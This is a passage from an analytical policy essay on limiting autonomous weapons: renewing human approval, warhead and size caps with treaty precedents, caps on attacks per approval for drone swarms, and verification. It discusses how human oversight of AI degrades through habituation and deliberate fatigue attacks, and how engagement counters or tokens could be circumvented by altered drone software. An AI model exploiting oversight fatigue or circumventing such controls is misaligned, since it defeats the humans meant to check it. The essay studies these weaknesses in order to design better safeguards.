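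Something similar seems to happen in ordinary work over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers' comments became 22% less frequent between their earliest and latest reviews. The AI's code may have improved, which would justify some of the change. Even at the end, reviewers were far from approving everything, perhaps because they had hours to respond.

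Having a weapon stop unless approval is renewed can also push officers towards renewing it. If letting approval lapse would drop a drone into a field or leave a platoon without cover, refusing has an immediate consequence that the officer can see, while the risk to people on the road is uncertain.

### Ways to keep the decision real

Requiring a reason for each renewal would slow down a reflexive "yes". Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs against automation bias make people think critically and check the machine's output independently. For example, an officer might have to mark every vehicle on the image before the drone's labels appear. A box for typed reasons would probably work less well, because people can paste the same sentence for every renewal.

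Varying the prompts might also help. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its assistant proposed but only 3% of single requests. This suggests that people look harder at some kinds of question, although plans may just need changing more often. An army could also occasionally insert practice images with an obvious reason to refuse, such as a school bus beside the tanks. Anthropic used this method to measure attention but did not test whether regular drills improve it.

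Researchers have tested how many weapons one operator can handle, though only in simulations. In one, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. They controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time, and their performance and grasp of the situation were significantly worse with 16. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked them to name the colour of the one that vanished. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. A limit on weapons per operator should therefore cover sudden handovers, such as when one officer takes over a wounded colleague's drones. Neither experiment can establish what the limit should be for renewing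 approval, because redirecting missiles and spotting a missing drone are different tasks from checking a picture of a road for refugees.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals, but they did not test either idea. Better interfaces have been tried, though. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who reviewed an AI's conversations for three months, and found that interface design could make repetitive work more bearable. The tutors still did not know whether their interventions mattered, so an officer who refuses a renewal should find out later what was on the road.

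An enemy could try to wear officers down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire out the people who approve AI agents' actions. On a battlefield, cheap decoys might tire officers out by triggering constant approval requests.

### Before launch or during the mission

If people approve badly when they approve often, one careful decision before launch might be better than a dozen quick renewals. A planning team can spend an hour on maps, intelligence and legal advice, far more than anyone could review in 18 seconds. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) summarises an online consultation on 28 May 2025 in which several governments emphasised control at these earlier stages. Germany said that people would mostly exercise control before the weapon selects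 and engages targets. Australia said that the law does not always require control at that moment. France also emphasised the earlier stages, but said that some situations need more direct control during use, such as deactivating the weapon where feasible.

Human Rights Watch replied that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because they have to weigh civilian harm at that moment. Mexico wanted people to be able to intervene when the situation on the ground has changed. This is the stronger position for long missions, because even careful planners can't know before launch that refugees will join the road an hour later.

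But that argument supports later checks only if they are good enough to catch the change. Suppose refugees arrive just over an hour into a six-hour patrol and stay. An officer who renews approval every 30 minutes has nine more chances to notice them. If each quick look has a 5% chance of success, as in Anthropic's long sessions, the officer has a 37% chance of noticing them. Two careful reviews, at two and four hours, with a 60% chance each, would raise that to 84%. An officer who decides only before launch has no chance of noticing them. The 37% is probably too high, because an officer who has missed something once is likely to miss it again.

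If officers renewed approval less often so that they could review each decision more carefully, a drone that lost contact would stay active for longer, unless it had a separate time limit for lost contact. For example, the control station could automatically confirm contact every few minutes, while an officer made a full review every two hours. The drone would stop 30 minutes after its last contact or two hours after the last human decision, whichever came first. An enemy could still stop it by jamming the signal for half an hour, but the officer would have time to look at the road. A treaty would have to say that the automatic signal never counts as approval, or armies could skip the reviews and rely on the signal alone.

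## Limits on the power, range and size of a single weapon

A limit on a weapon's destructive power doesn't depend on anyone's attention, and an enemy can't defeat it by jamming. If an officer renews a drone's approval without noticing the refugees on the road, the size of the warhead largely determines how many of them a strike can hurt. But negotiators have to choose which quantity to limit and where to set the limit, and states have often built weapons up to the limit.

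### What a treaty could measure

| Quantity | How engineers measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive mass | Weight of the explosive, converted to the amount of TNT that gives the same blast | A small charge shaped to pierce armour can destroy a tank |
| Nuclear yield | Energy released, in thousands of tons (kilotons) of TNT | Nobody can measure it directly without exploding a weapon |
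| Payload | The heaviest load the vehicle can carry | The owner can trade fuel for explosive |
| Range | The farthest the vehicle can travel with a given load | An aircraft that need not return can reach twice as far |
| Physical size | Weight or dimensions of the whole weapon | Better components fit more power into the same space |

Of these, explosive mass is most directly connected to the danger to bystanders. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) suggests that rules on urban fighting might single out autonomous weapons with explosive or kinetic effects, because these can put civilians in immediate danger. But a casing packed with steel balls can injure people well beyond the blast, so two warheads with the same explosive mass may not be equally dangerous.

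### How states behaved at earlier limits

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. Four years later it had a version that also exploded on hitting something soft, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles*, a page on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Russia then invited other governments to St Petersburg, where they agreed in 1868 not to use explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars with one another.

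The ICRC's text of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* gives no calculation for the 400 grams and states only that a commission had fixed the limits "by common agreement". The number was practical because rifle bullets weighed tens of grams and most artillery shells weighed kilograms, so armies had little to give up. Manufacturers soon made shells close to the limit. In the 1870s the Hotchkiss company sold a 37-millimetre gun whose explosive shells weighed about 450 grams.

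The limit has not survived as written. Air forces routinely fire modern 20-millimetre explosive shells, which weigh about 100 grams, at aircraft and vehicles. A narrower rule remains against using bullets that explode inside the human body, so the ban now depends more on the injury a projectile causes than on its weight.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of both individual warships and whole fleets. No battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty achieved a good deal before Japan left at the end of 1936. The signatories scrapped many ships and largely stopped building battleships for over a decade.

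The treaty treated cruisers differently, limiting each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not limiting their number. Few cruisers had been that large, but the major navies quickly began building to the maximum. A further treaty in 1930 limited cruisers more tightly but exempted warships of up to 600 tons. Japan put so many weapons on one class of these small ships that one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in rough seas in 1934. Japan also designed its Mogami cruisers with 6.1-inch guns that shipyards could replace with 8-inch ones, and made the change after it had left the treaties. A drone with a small warhead and a large empty space beside it would similarly raise the suspicion that its owner might later fit a larger warhead.

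A third limit was hard to verify because explosive yield was hard to measure from a distance. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, though both could keep larger warheads and did. Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, but the strength of these waves depends on the rock they pass through. An explosion in Kazakhstan produced stronger distant signals than an equal one in Nevada. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the government was overestimating Soviet yields. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a legal test of 150 kilotons can look like one of 300. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had measured explosions at each other's test sites and agreed on better checks.

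Export controls on missiles combine payload and range. Since 1987, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of supplier states, have applied a strong presumption against exporting rockets or drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. 500 kg was roughly the weight of a crude first nuclear warhead. The export version of Russia's Iskander missile carries 480 kg for 280 km. BrahMos, a missile developed by India and Russia, had an official range of 290 km until India joined the regime in 2016. India tested a longer-range version the next year.

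The regime has a sensible rule against evading its threshold by advertising a missile with a heavier payload and shorter range. A missile sold as carrying 600 kg for 250 km is over the threshold if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km with more fuel. But members interpret the rules themselves, and in 2020 the United States began treating drones slower than 800 km/h more leniently, which made large American drones easier to sell.

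### Keeping nuclear warheads off autonomous weapons

A cap on conventional explosives would change little at present. Harpy 2, an Israeli loitering munition, carries 51 pounds (23 kg) of explosive, so a cap of several hundred kilograms would not affect it. The most useful limit would be a ban on nuclear warheads in autonomous weapons. A ban would not require a numerical limit, so it would avoid the dispute over yields, but it would have to be negotiated outside the CCW, which deals with conventional weapons.

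Russia's Poseidon shows how difficult these limits would be to write. It is a very large, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, designed to cross an ocean. President Putin announced it in 2018 as one of several weapons that could get past American missile defences, and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under reactor power for the first time. Published estimates of its yield range from about 2 to 100 megatons.

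Poseidon may not be an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition if an officer chooses a port before launch and the torpedo only navigates there. A ban on nuclear-armed autonomous weapons could therefore exclude the weapon that worries people most. A ban on nuclear warheads in every uncrewed vehicle would cover Poseidon, but it would also cover every nuclear missile, and no nuclear-armed state would accept that.

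Travel time might be a better dividing line. A long-range ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour and a slow cruise missile in perhaps three hours. A torpedo covering 8,000 km at 100 km/h would take more than three days. In that time the war could end, or the launch could turn out to have been a mistake. States could forbid any uncrewed vehicle from travelling with a nuclear warhead for more than, say, six hours. Judging by the treaty cruisers, though, a navy might respond by launching the torpedo from a submarine five hours from the coast.

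Requiring renewed approval would not solve the problem either. Russia built the torpedo to retaliate after an enemy has destroyed Moscow, so it can't depend on Moscow to keep renewing approval. If the torpedo disarmed when approval lapsed, it couldn't retaliate, and if it stayed armed, the requirement would have no effect.

Governments have so far concentrated on the decision to launch. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear-armed states to declare that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons. The resolution does not address delivery vehicles, so Poseidon could spend three days under water without violating it if Russia's president had ordered the launch.

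No nuclear-armed state voted for even this resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia considered the debate premature because the nuclear powers had not first discussed the matter among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the text ignored AI's potential benefits for command systems.

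Few of them reject the principle. The resolution notes that China and the United States affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, and that France and Britain have a similar long-standing policy. They seem to object more to other states setting the standard. RSIS interprets the no votes as an attempt to guard against new expectations, even non-binding ones. The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation said the new resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

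Pakistan objected that the resolution left out AI-related nuclear risks beyond command systems. A nuclear torpedo that navigates by itself would be one example. The Assembly put command systems back on the agenda for its 2026 session, but a rule on the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons would need a separate proposal.

### A minimum size

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has nearly the opposite worry, that autonomous weapons will become too small. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), he describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish whose three grams of explosive could kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. Since nobody would have to supervise each one, a small group could launch them all at once, perhaps against every man of fighting age in a city. Russell argues that this would make them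 weapons of mass destruction, and that an attack could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing an obvious threshold.

The scenario is speculative, but a million very small drones could fit in a shipping container. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves each drone a space about four centimetres across. It is uncertain whether drones that small could fly far enough through wind and find particular people. Russell's point does not depend on there being a million drones, since even 10,000 could kill a great many people.

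In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to a meeting in Boston. According to Russell's account in Issues in Science and Technology, the discussion seemed to be making no progress until the group considered a limited ban, which would set a minimum weight and explosive payload to rule out small anti-personnel weapons. Major powers could still develop autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell cites the 400-gram rule as a precedent and thinks it still holds "at least approximately". This overstates how well the rule has held, because armies now fire many lighter explosive shells.

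*A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), a policy roadmap by Russell, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and others, also tried to find common ground between the two camps. It acknowledges that the weapons pose serious legal and strategic problems, and that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to civilians. A minimum size would suit people who believe both, because larger weapons, which could carry better sensors, would remain legal.

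A weapon's size also gives inspectors evidence of its intended targets, which are harder to check directly. Whether a weapon falls under the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people depends partly on its software, which an army could change overnight. But a drone carrying a three-gram charge can't destroy a tank, however it is programmed. An inspector who finds a warehouse full of such drones can reasonably infer that their main targets are people.

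Russell has doubts about setting a minimum. It would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill, while a total ban keeps the moral principle simple. Manufacturers would press for smaller and cheaper weapons, and a black market would probably appear. Russell still thinks an agreement on a minimum would be better than nothing.

The compromise was attractive because the major military powers might accept it, but Russia and the United States opposed negotiating any binding treaty at the November 2026 conference. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute responded in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) by urging states to take the issue elsewhere. If states negotiate without the major powers, they have less reason to settle for a rule designed to win them over.

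### Why a maximum rewards small weapons

The physics of explosions makes it hard to replace a minimum with a maximum. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive mass. If *r* is that distance, *m* the mass and *k* a constant that depends on the chosen pressure, then

*r* = *k* × *m*^(1/3).

Eight times as much explosive therefore only doubles the radius. The area inside the circle grows with the square of the radius, so it becomes four times as large. But if someone divides the explosive into *n* equal charges and spreads them out so that the circles don't overlap, the total area is

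*n* × π*k*² × (*m*/*n*)^(2/3) = *n*^(1/3) × π*k*² × *m*^(2/3).

The total area is thus *n*^(1/3) times that of the single charge, so splitting the charge into eight exactly doubles the area. The table compares different ways of dividing one tonne of explosive. It uses the pressure that the full tonne produces 100 metres away, which is roughly enough to break windows.

| Number of charges | Mass of each | Radius of each | Total area |
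|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 kg | 100 m | 3.1 hectares |
| 8 | 125 kg | 50 m | 6.3 hectares |
| 1,000 | 1 kg | 10 m | 31 hectares |
| 1,000,000 | 1 g | 1 m | 314 hectares |

If a treaty limited autonomous weapons to 125 kg of explosive each, an army could comply by replacing every weapon that carries a tonne of explosive with eight that carry 125 kg. The eight could cover twice the area with the same amount of explosive. Every weapon in Russell's scenario would also be legal, since its charge is less than 1/40,000 of the limit.

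The formula exaggerates the advantage in some ways. A small explosion produces a shorter pulse of pressure, which does less damage to a building than a long pulse of the same strength, and a thousand small charges won't break into a deep bunker. Each small weapon also needs its own motor, battery and sensors, so dividing the explosive adds expense and weight.

Against people, however, the formula probably understates the advantage. Most of a bomb's blast hits empty ground, whereas a drone that finds a person can explode beside them. A million three-gram charges contain three tonnes of explosive, about as much as seven American 2,000-pound bombs. Those seven bombs could kill hundreds of people in a crowded place, but far fewer than a million.

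A maximum limits the worst result of one mistaken attack, while a minimum makes it harder to attack huge numbers of people separately. A treaty could include both, but it might also need a cap on numbers, because an army could still build as many weapons as it liked between the two limits.

### Objections to a minimum

*Heavier weapons could harm more bystanders.* Kargu-2, a Turkish drone about the size of a dinner plate, carries three pounds of explosive, about 450 times as much as Russell's imagined quadcopter. By the cube-root rule, its blast radius would be nearly eight times as large and its blast area about 59 times as large. An army that wanted to kill one sniper in a block of flats would do less harm to the neighbours with the smaller weapon. The objection is serious because a minimum could prohibit the most precise weapon available for a lawful attack.

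The effect of a minimum size for drones depends on what the treaty measures. If it sets a minimum explosive mass, manufacturers have to add explosive. If it sets a minimum total weight, they can add a larger battery or a sturdier frame and keep the charge small. A minimum weight would still make huge swarms harder to transport. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts submunitions only if each weighs more than four kilograms and other conditions are met. If drones had to meet the same minimum, a million would weigh 4,000 tonnes and need about 150 shipping containers instead of one. The rule would have to apply to each part that flies separately, or a four-kilogram drone could release dozens of tiny ones.

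A minimum weight of four kilograms would be demanding, since some loitering munitions that soldiers carry in a backpack weigh less. These would remain legal if they attacked only targets chosen by a human, but armies would no longer be allowed to make them autonomous.

*Any number is arbitrary*, but a limit can still work if the weapons just above it are much less dangerous in large numbers than the ones it rules out. There is no moral difference between 399 grams and 401, and designers will build weapons that only just comply, as has happened with consumer drones. The United States requires owners to register recreational drones of 250 grams or more, and the Chinese manufacturer DJI sells several that weigh 249 grams. These are still lighter than most drones, so the threshold influenced the design in the intended direction.

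States also give up less by accepting a limit when few useful weapons are close to it, as in 1868. More weapons would be close to a limit today. Three grams of explosive can kill a person and three pounds can destroy a vehicle, but a hand grenade contains around 180 grams, and small drones in Ukraine regularly drop grenades on soldiers. A minimum weight might also rule out small interceptors that ram other drones, although these threaten few people. A treaty could exempt interceptors that carry no explosive, since inspectors could check for explosive more easily than they could check target lists.

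*Anyone can convert a civilian drone.* Russell (2022) accepts much of this objection in the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*. Open-source AI and light onboard computers can turn a photography drone into an autonomous weapon, and nobody can practically stop the software from spreading. A militia that converts drones is unlikely to check whether they meet a weight limit.

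Russell replies that states should concentrate on preventing very large numbers of weapons. The American nuclear regulator limits how much uranium a person may buy or possess, and states could similarly stop groups from repurposing civilian products by the thousand. Russell told Breaking Defense that no spy agency could find everyone making a few armed drones, but that a treaty with inspections could prevent countries and companies from openly mass-producing them. The defence analyst Paul Scharre said in the same article that a growing threat would also encourage people to develop countermeasures. Carefully applied reflective tape can already fool some recognition software.

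This reply is convincing for armed groups that depend on buying drones, because an order for 50,000 is hard to hide from the seller. It is much weaker for governments, because a country with drone factories on Ukraine's scale could make very small autonomous weapons without buying finished drones from abroad.

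## Limits on how many targets a weapon or swarm may attack

An army can launch a thousand weapons at once even if the size of each one is limited. With older weapons, the number of people available to fire them limited the number of attacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that one person can control only one drone, decides at human speed and may refuse an unethical order. If attacks need no human attention, the only limit on their number is how many weapons the army has.

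The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks. The Pentagon is paying companies to develop software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, that would let one ordinary service member command a whole group of drones by text or voice. It announced progress on the software on 19 November, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

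A person could still approve each attack by drones that use this kind of software, so the software does not by itself make them autonomous weapons. But if the drones also chose their own targets and one approval covered 1,000 drones, 60 approvals would cover every drone in the purchase.

### Attacks per approval

The most useful quantity to cap is the number of attacks that one human approval makes possible. If an approval covers *W* weapons and allows each of them *E* engagements, that number is

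*A* = *W* × *E*.

The table shows how different caps would apply to three examples. The first is a ship's defensive gun that may make 50 engagements per approval. The second is 1,000 single-use drones released together under one approval, and the third is 100 reusable drones with ten engagements each.

| Case | Attacks per approval | Cap of 10 engagements per weapon | Cap of 100 weapons per approval | Cap of 100 attacks per approval |
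|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | 1 × 50 = 50 | Over | Within | Within |
| Single-use drones | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | Within | Over | Over |
| Reusable drones | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | Within | Within | Over |

A cap on engagements per weapon prohibits the gun, which protects a crew, but allows the 1,000 drones. A cap on the number of weapons prohibits those drones but allows the reusable ones, which can make just as many attacks. Only a cap on the number of weapons multiplied by engagements per weapon prohibits both groups of drones while allowing the gun.

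A treaty that capped engagements per "system" would leave open whether a swarm counts as one system or many. Hankyoreh 21 describes a since-deleted limit in the June 2026 Geneva draft as covering how many engagements an autonomous weapon could carry out by itself. If 1,000 linked drones each attacked once, they would use 1,000 engagements under a single cap if counted as one system, but only one engagement each if counted as 1,000 systems.

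The treaty would also have to define what counts as one attack. If a human could choose a group of targets and count attacking them all as one attack, a commander could call a town's whole garrison a group. It would be safer to count each release of a munition, or each burst from a gun, even when several hit the same target. An army would then use up its allowance faster against targets that take several hits to destroy.

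A cap on attacks per approval ties the total number of attacks to the number of people approving them. It doesn't limit the total, because officers can keep approving more. If a proper check takes two minutes, one officer can give 30 approvals an hour. With two attacks per approval, 1,000 attacks in an hour would take 17 officers. Without a cap, one officer could authorise all 1,000 with a single two-minute check.

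### Are large swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in drone swarms, argues that some swarms are weapons of mass destruction. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, defines a swarm as uncrewed vehicles that adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. If people coordinate every drone, live or by programming them in advance, he calls them "drones en masse", however many there are. His argument covers only swarms that are armed, move by themselves and choose their own targets.

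If these swarms counted as weapons of mass destruction, the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty would bar states from stationing them in orbit or on the ocean floor, though neither treaty defines the term.

Definitions of the term vary widely, and one review found 20 in use within the US government alone. Kallenborn therefore derives three criteria from what separates nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from other weapons.

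A swarm with enough drones can pass any threshold for mass casualties. As a rough baseline, *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) suggests 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. Together they would carry about 180 kg of explosive, less than half of what a single 2,000-pound bomb contains, but they could attack up to 1,000 targets.

Kallenborn argues on moral grounds that these swarms cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. They might, for example, confuse a farmer holding a rake with a man holding a rifle. Communication between drones can make this worse, because one drone may mistake civilian vehicles for military transports and pass the error on to all the others. He accepts that a swarm is morally no different from other long-range munitions if a human chooses its targets.

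*Method of action.* Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons harm people through radiation, poison or disease. Swarms use ordinary explosives and bullets, so they do not meet this criterion. Kallenborn considers meeting the other two sufficient. *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), by Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer and member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, also puts swarms in this category.

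The first criterion, the capacity to cause mass casualties, is too broad because enough rifles would also meet it. A swarm differs in how little human attention it needs, since a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them. A cap on attacks per approval addresses that difference directly, however the weapon is classified.

Paul Scharre, the best-known critic, was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny drones hunt people down. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his list of the film's assumptions: governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence exists, governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He thought these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". In his article, excerpted by his think tank CNAS (2017), he called the film "very much science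 fiction".

Governments have since begun mass-producing small drones, though not for killing civilians in large numbers. Scharre's point about defences has held up better. Kallenborn concedes that the harm depends on a swarm's size, armament and opponents, and cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market. He considers swarms a poor substitute for nuclear deterrence because an attacker can't be confident that the drones will get through. A few drones can still be dangerous to an unprepared target. In one model he cites, eight drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences and scored about four hits, although jamming would have reduced the number of hits considerably.

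The number of attacks a swarm carries out also depends on its reliability. Three quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets, according to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. At that rate, 1,000 drones would carry out 250 attacks. But this figure comes from drones facing heavy jamming and soldiers trained to stop them, and civilians have much less protection. Choussat also argues that armies still need human pilots mainly to tell enemies from their own side, a need that would not constrain an attacker willing to kill anyone.

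A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, objects that terrorists have had trucks and rifles for decades, so their record with those is a better guide to the danger. Another replies that no other non-nuclear cargo of the same size could threaten so much of a city. The objection gives good reason to doubt that terrorists will soon use large swarms, but it has little bearing on governments that buy drones by the tens of thousands. So far, no swarm that has appeared in public fits the term "weapon of mass destruction" as well as the swarms a government could probably build.

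### What swarms had done by late 2026

The largest drone demonstrations have shown the least independence. Intel flew 2,018 drones at once in 2018, according to the Modern War Institute, but light-show drones usually follow preprogrammed paths, so under Kallenborn's definition they are "drones en masse", not a swarm. A Pentagon test that he dates to January 2017 came closer to a true swarm, with 103 unarmed micro-drones making decisions collectively. In the 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell, one person directed up to 100 robots, but the targets were printed tags.

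There is little evidence from combat. In January 2018, 13 improvised drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all, but the group responsible claimed to have destroyed a missile launcher, and Kallenborn found no independent confirmation. The attack also used drones en masse, not a true swarm. Kallenborn writes in *Swarming Drones* that Israel became the first state to use a true swarm in combat in May 2021.

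More recent demonstrations show more independence, but with few drones. In January 2025 Sweden presented a formation of ten quadcopters that sent video to operators on the ground, according to Gosselin-Malo (2025) in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*. In a 2026 test in Oklahoma, software from the American company Shield AI coordinated two very different types of drone and reassigned targets among them in flight without human input, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026). A single Swedish drone went further, choosing and striking its own target, but it relied on a map that a person had drawn, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

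CETC, a state-owned Chinese company that develops drone swarms, wrote in September 2026 that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being effective in combat, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026). CETC considers swarms of identical drones mature, but reports remaining problems with coordinating different types, recognising small targets against cluttered backgrounds and adapting tactics to an enemy. These admissions are fairly credible because CETC has an interest in making its products sound good.

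No one seems to have publicly demonstrated hundreds of armed drones choosing their own targets, as they do in the film *Slaughterbots*. Max Tegmark said in the Future of Life Institute's November 2026 statement that slaughterbots are already killing civilians, which may be true of individual weapons but not of swarms that large. A cap of 100 attacks per approval would therefore take away a capability that armies are still developing, so here too states would give up less by agreeing early.

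### Building a count limit into the weapon

A reusable drone can use an engagement counter like the one in the approval cycle described earlier, with the firing circuit locking when the count reaches zero. The device that checks permissions should lower the count just before the weapon fires. If power failed between the two steps, the drone would then lose an unused attack, whereas lowering the count after firing could give it an extra one.

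A counter does nothing to limit single-use drones, so their limit has to be in the permission. The control station could sign a permission that lists up to 20 drones by name, and each drone would reject any permission with a longer list. Releasing 1,000 drones would then take 50 permissions, or 100 minutes of one officer's time at two minutes per permission.

A commander might instead want 100 drones to search an area but make no more than 20 attacks in total. The station could issue 20 single-use tokens, and a drone would need one to attack. Eighty drones would start without a token and could only search. If one of them found a tank, a drone with a token could send it by radio and erase its own copy. If the radio failed, the drone without a token could not attack, and if a drone carrying a token was shot down, the group would have one attack fewer. Both failures would lead to too few attacks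 rather than too many. The weak point is that a drone with altered software might keep a copy of a token it passes on.

Another option is to cap how many weapons may be linked, for example by having each drone accept messages from no more than 19 others. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* recommends that definitions identify swarming weapons separately, partly because designers may intend them to succeed by saturating defences rather than by precision. But capping links restricts coordination more than numbers. Fifty groups of 20 drones could each search a different district without communicating with the other groups. They would cope less well with losses and might attack some targets twice. Those weaknesses would matter in an attack on an air-defence battery but hardly at all in an attack on a crowd.

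Launching several groups is also the obvious way around a limit on each approval. Kallenborn expects that a treaty restricting swarms of more than 1,000 drones might lead an adversary to build one of 999. He still sees a benefit, because a swarm of 10,000 becomes less likely and defenders can plan for a smaller attack. Defenders would lose that benefit if the adversary launched ten swarms of 999 drones.

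Splitting a swarm into 50 groups doesn't defeat the purpose of the limit if each group needs its own careful approval. The danger is that the station signs 50 permissions after one click, or that an officer clicks 50 times in a minute. A treaty could require a minimum interval between approvals by the same person. It could also count together all the weapons that one unit launches in the same area within an hour, although a determined army could divide the attack between units. A counter inside a drone can't detect such a split, because each drone has information only about its own permission.

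### Defence against mass attack

The strongest objection to a low count limit is that people could die because the weapon defending them stops firing. Suppose 50 missiles approach a ship whose gun locks after ten engagements. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. A sailor who takes five seconds to approve ten more engagements uses up half of that time. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes a minute to cover the same distance, so the delay matters much less.

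Defending against a swarm with another swarm could require more drones than the attacker uses. In a simulation described in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), the defender needed about twice as many drones as the effective number of attackers. That effective number grew 10 to 100 times if the defending drones' weapons had too short a range. Against an effective 50 attackers, the defender would need about 100 drones, or five approvals if each covered 20 drones. If short range raised the effective number to 500, the defender would need about 1,000 drones and 50 approvals. At five seconds per approval, one person would take more than four minutes, and the attack could be over by then. This is only one simulated scenario, but it suggests that a cap suited to attacking drones could be far too low for defending ones.

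A ship's gun may not need a full exemption from the cap. With a cap of 50, the gun could sound an alarm when it had 20 engagements left and keep firing while a sailor renewed its permission. If it took three seconds per target, the crew would have a minute to respond. The gun may run out of ammunition before it reaches the cap, since one that carries 1,500 rounds and fires 100 in each burst is empty after 15 bursts. An exemption would make a difference mainly if the attack had killed or injured everyone who could renew the permission. The cap would also limit how long a gun with a faulty radar could keep firing at false targets. It would not prevent a fatal mistake in a single engagement, like either of the Patriot shootdowns in 2003.

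If states want an exemption, limiting it to attacks on objects would not be enough, because a bus and an airliner are objects with people inside. Kallenborn mentions a narrower option, which is to allow autonomous swarms to attack only other drones, so that only machines are destroyed. He notes that the swarm would still have to distinguish crewed from uncrewed craft, which might be easier than distinguishing soldiers from civilians but is "certainly not a trivial task". A supersonic missile is fairly easy to identify as uncrewed, but a slow attack drone is much harder because it can fly at the speed of a light aircraft, and Ukraine has turned some light aircraft into attack drones.

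The software that restricts an interceptor to drones could be changed to make it attack lorries. An army with 10,000 exempt interceptors might then have 10,000 uncapped weapons for attacking people. Interceptors without explosives would be harder to misuse this way, and a gun bolted to a ship or a building can't travel to a city.

Kallenborn illustrates the second point with a gun turret that chooses its own targets. On the Antarctic sea ice it threatens almost nobody, but on wheels it could reach a research station. An exemption would therefore be most likely to hold for fixed or ship-mounted weapons that fire only at incoming missiles and drones. Free-flying interceptors could have a higher cap than attack drones, but they should still have one.

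## Checking that the limits are there and stay there

An inspector can see whether a gun is bolted to a ship or mounted on wheels. Checking that the gun locks after 50 engagements is much harder, because that limit may exist only in a file that the owner can edit as soon as the inspector leaves.

### What an inspector could observe

The table assumes that a state lets inspectors handle its weapons but does not show them its targeting software.

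| Limit | What an inspector can observe | What the owner could change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Size or weight | Direct measurement | Very little without building a different weapon |
| Explosive mass | The weight of the charge in an opened sample | The warhead, if there is room for a larger one |
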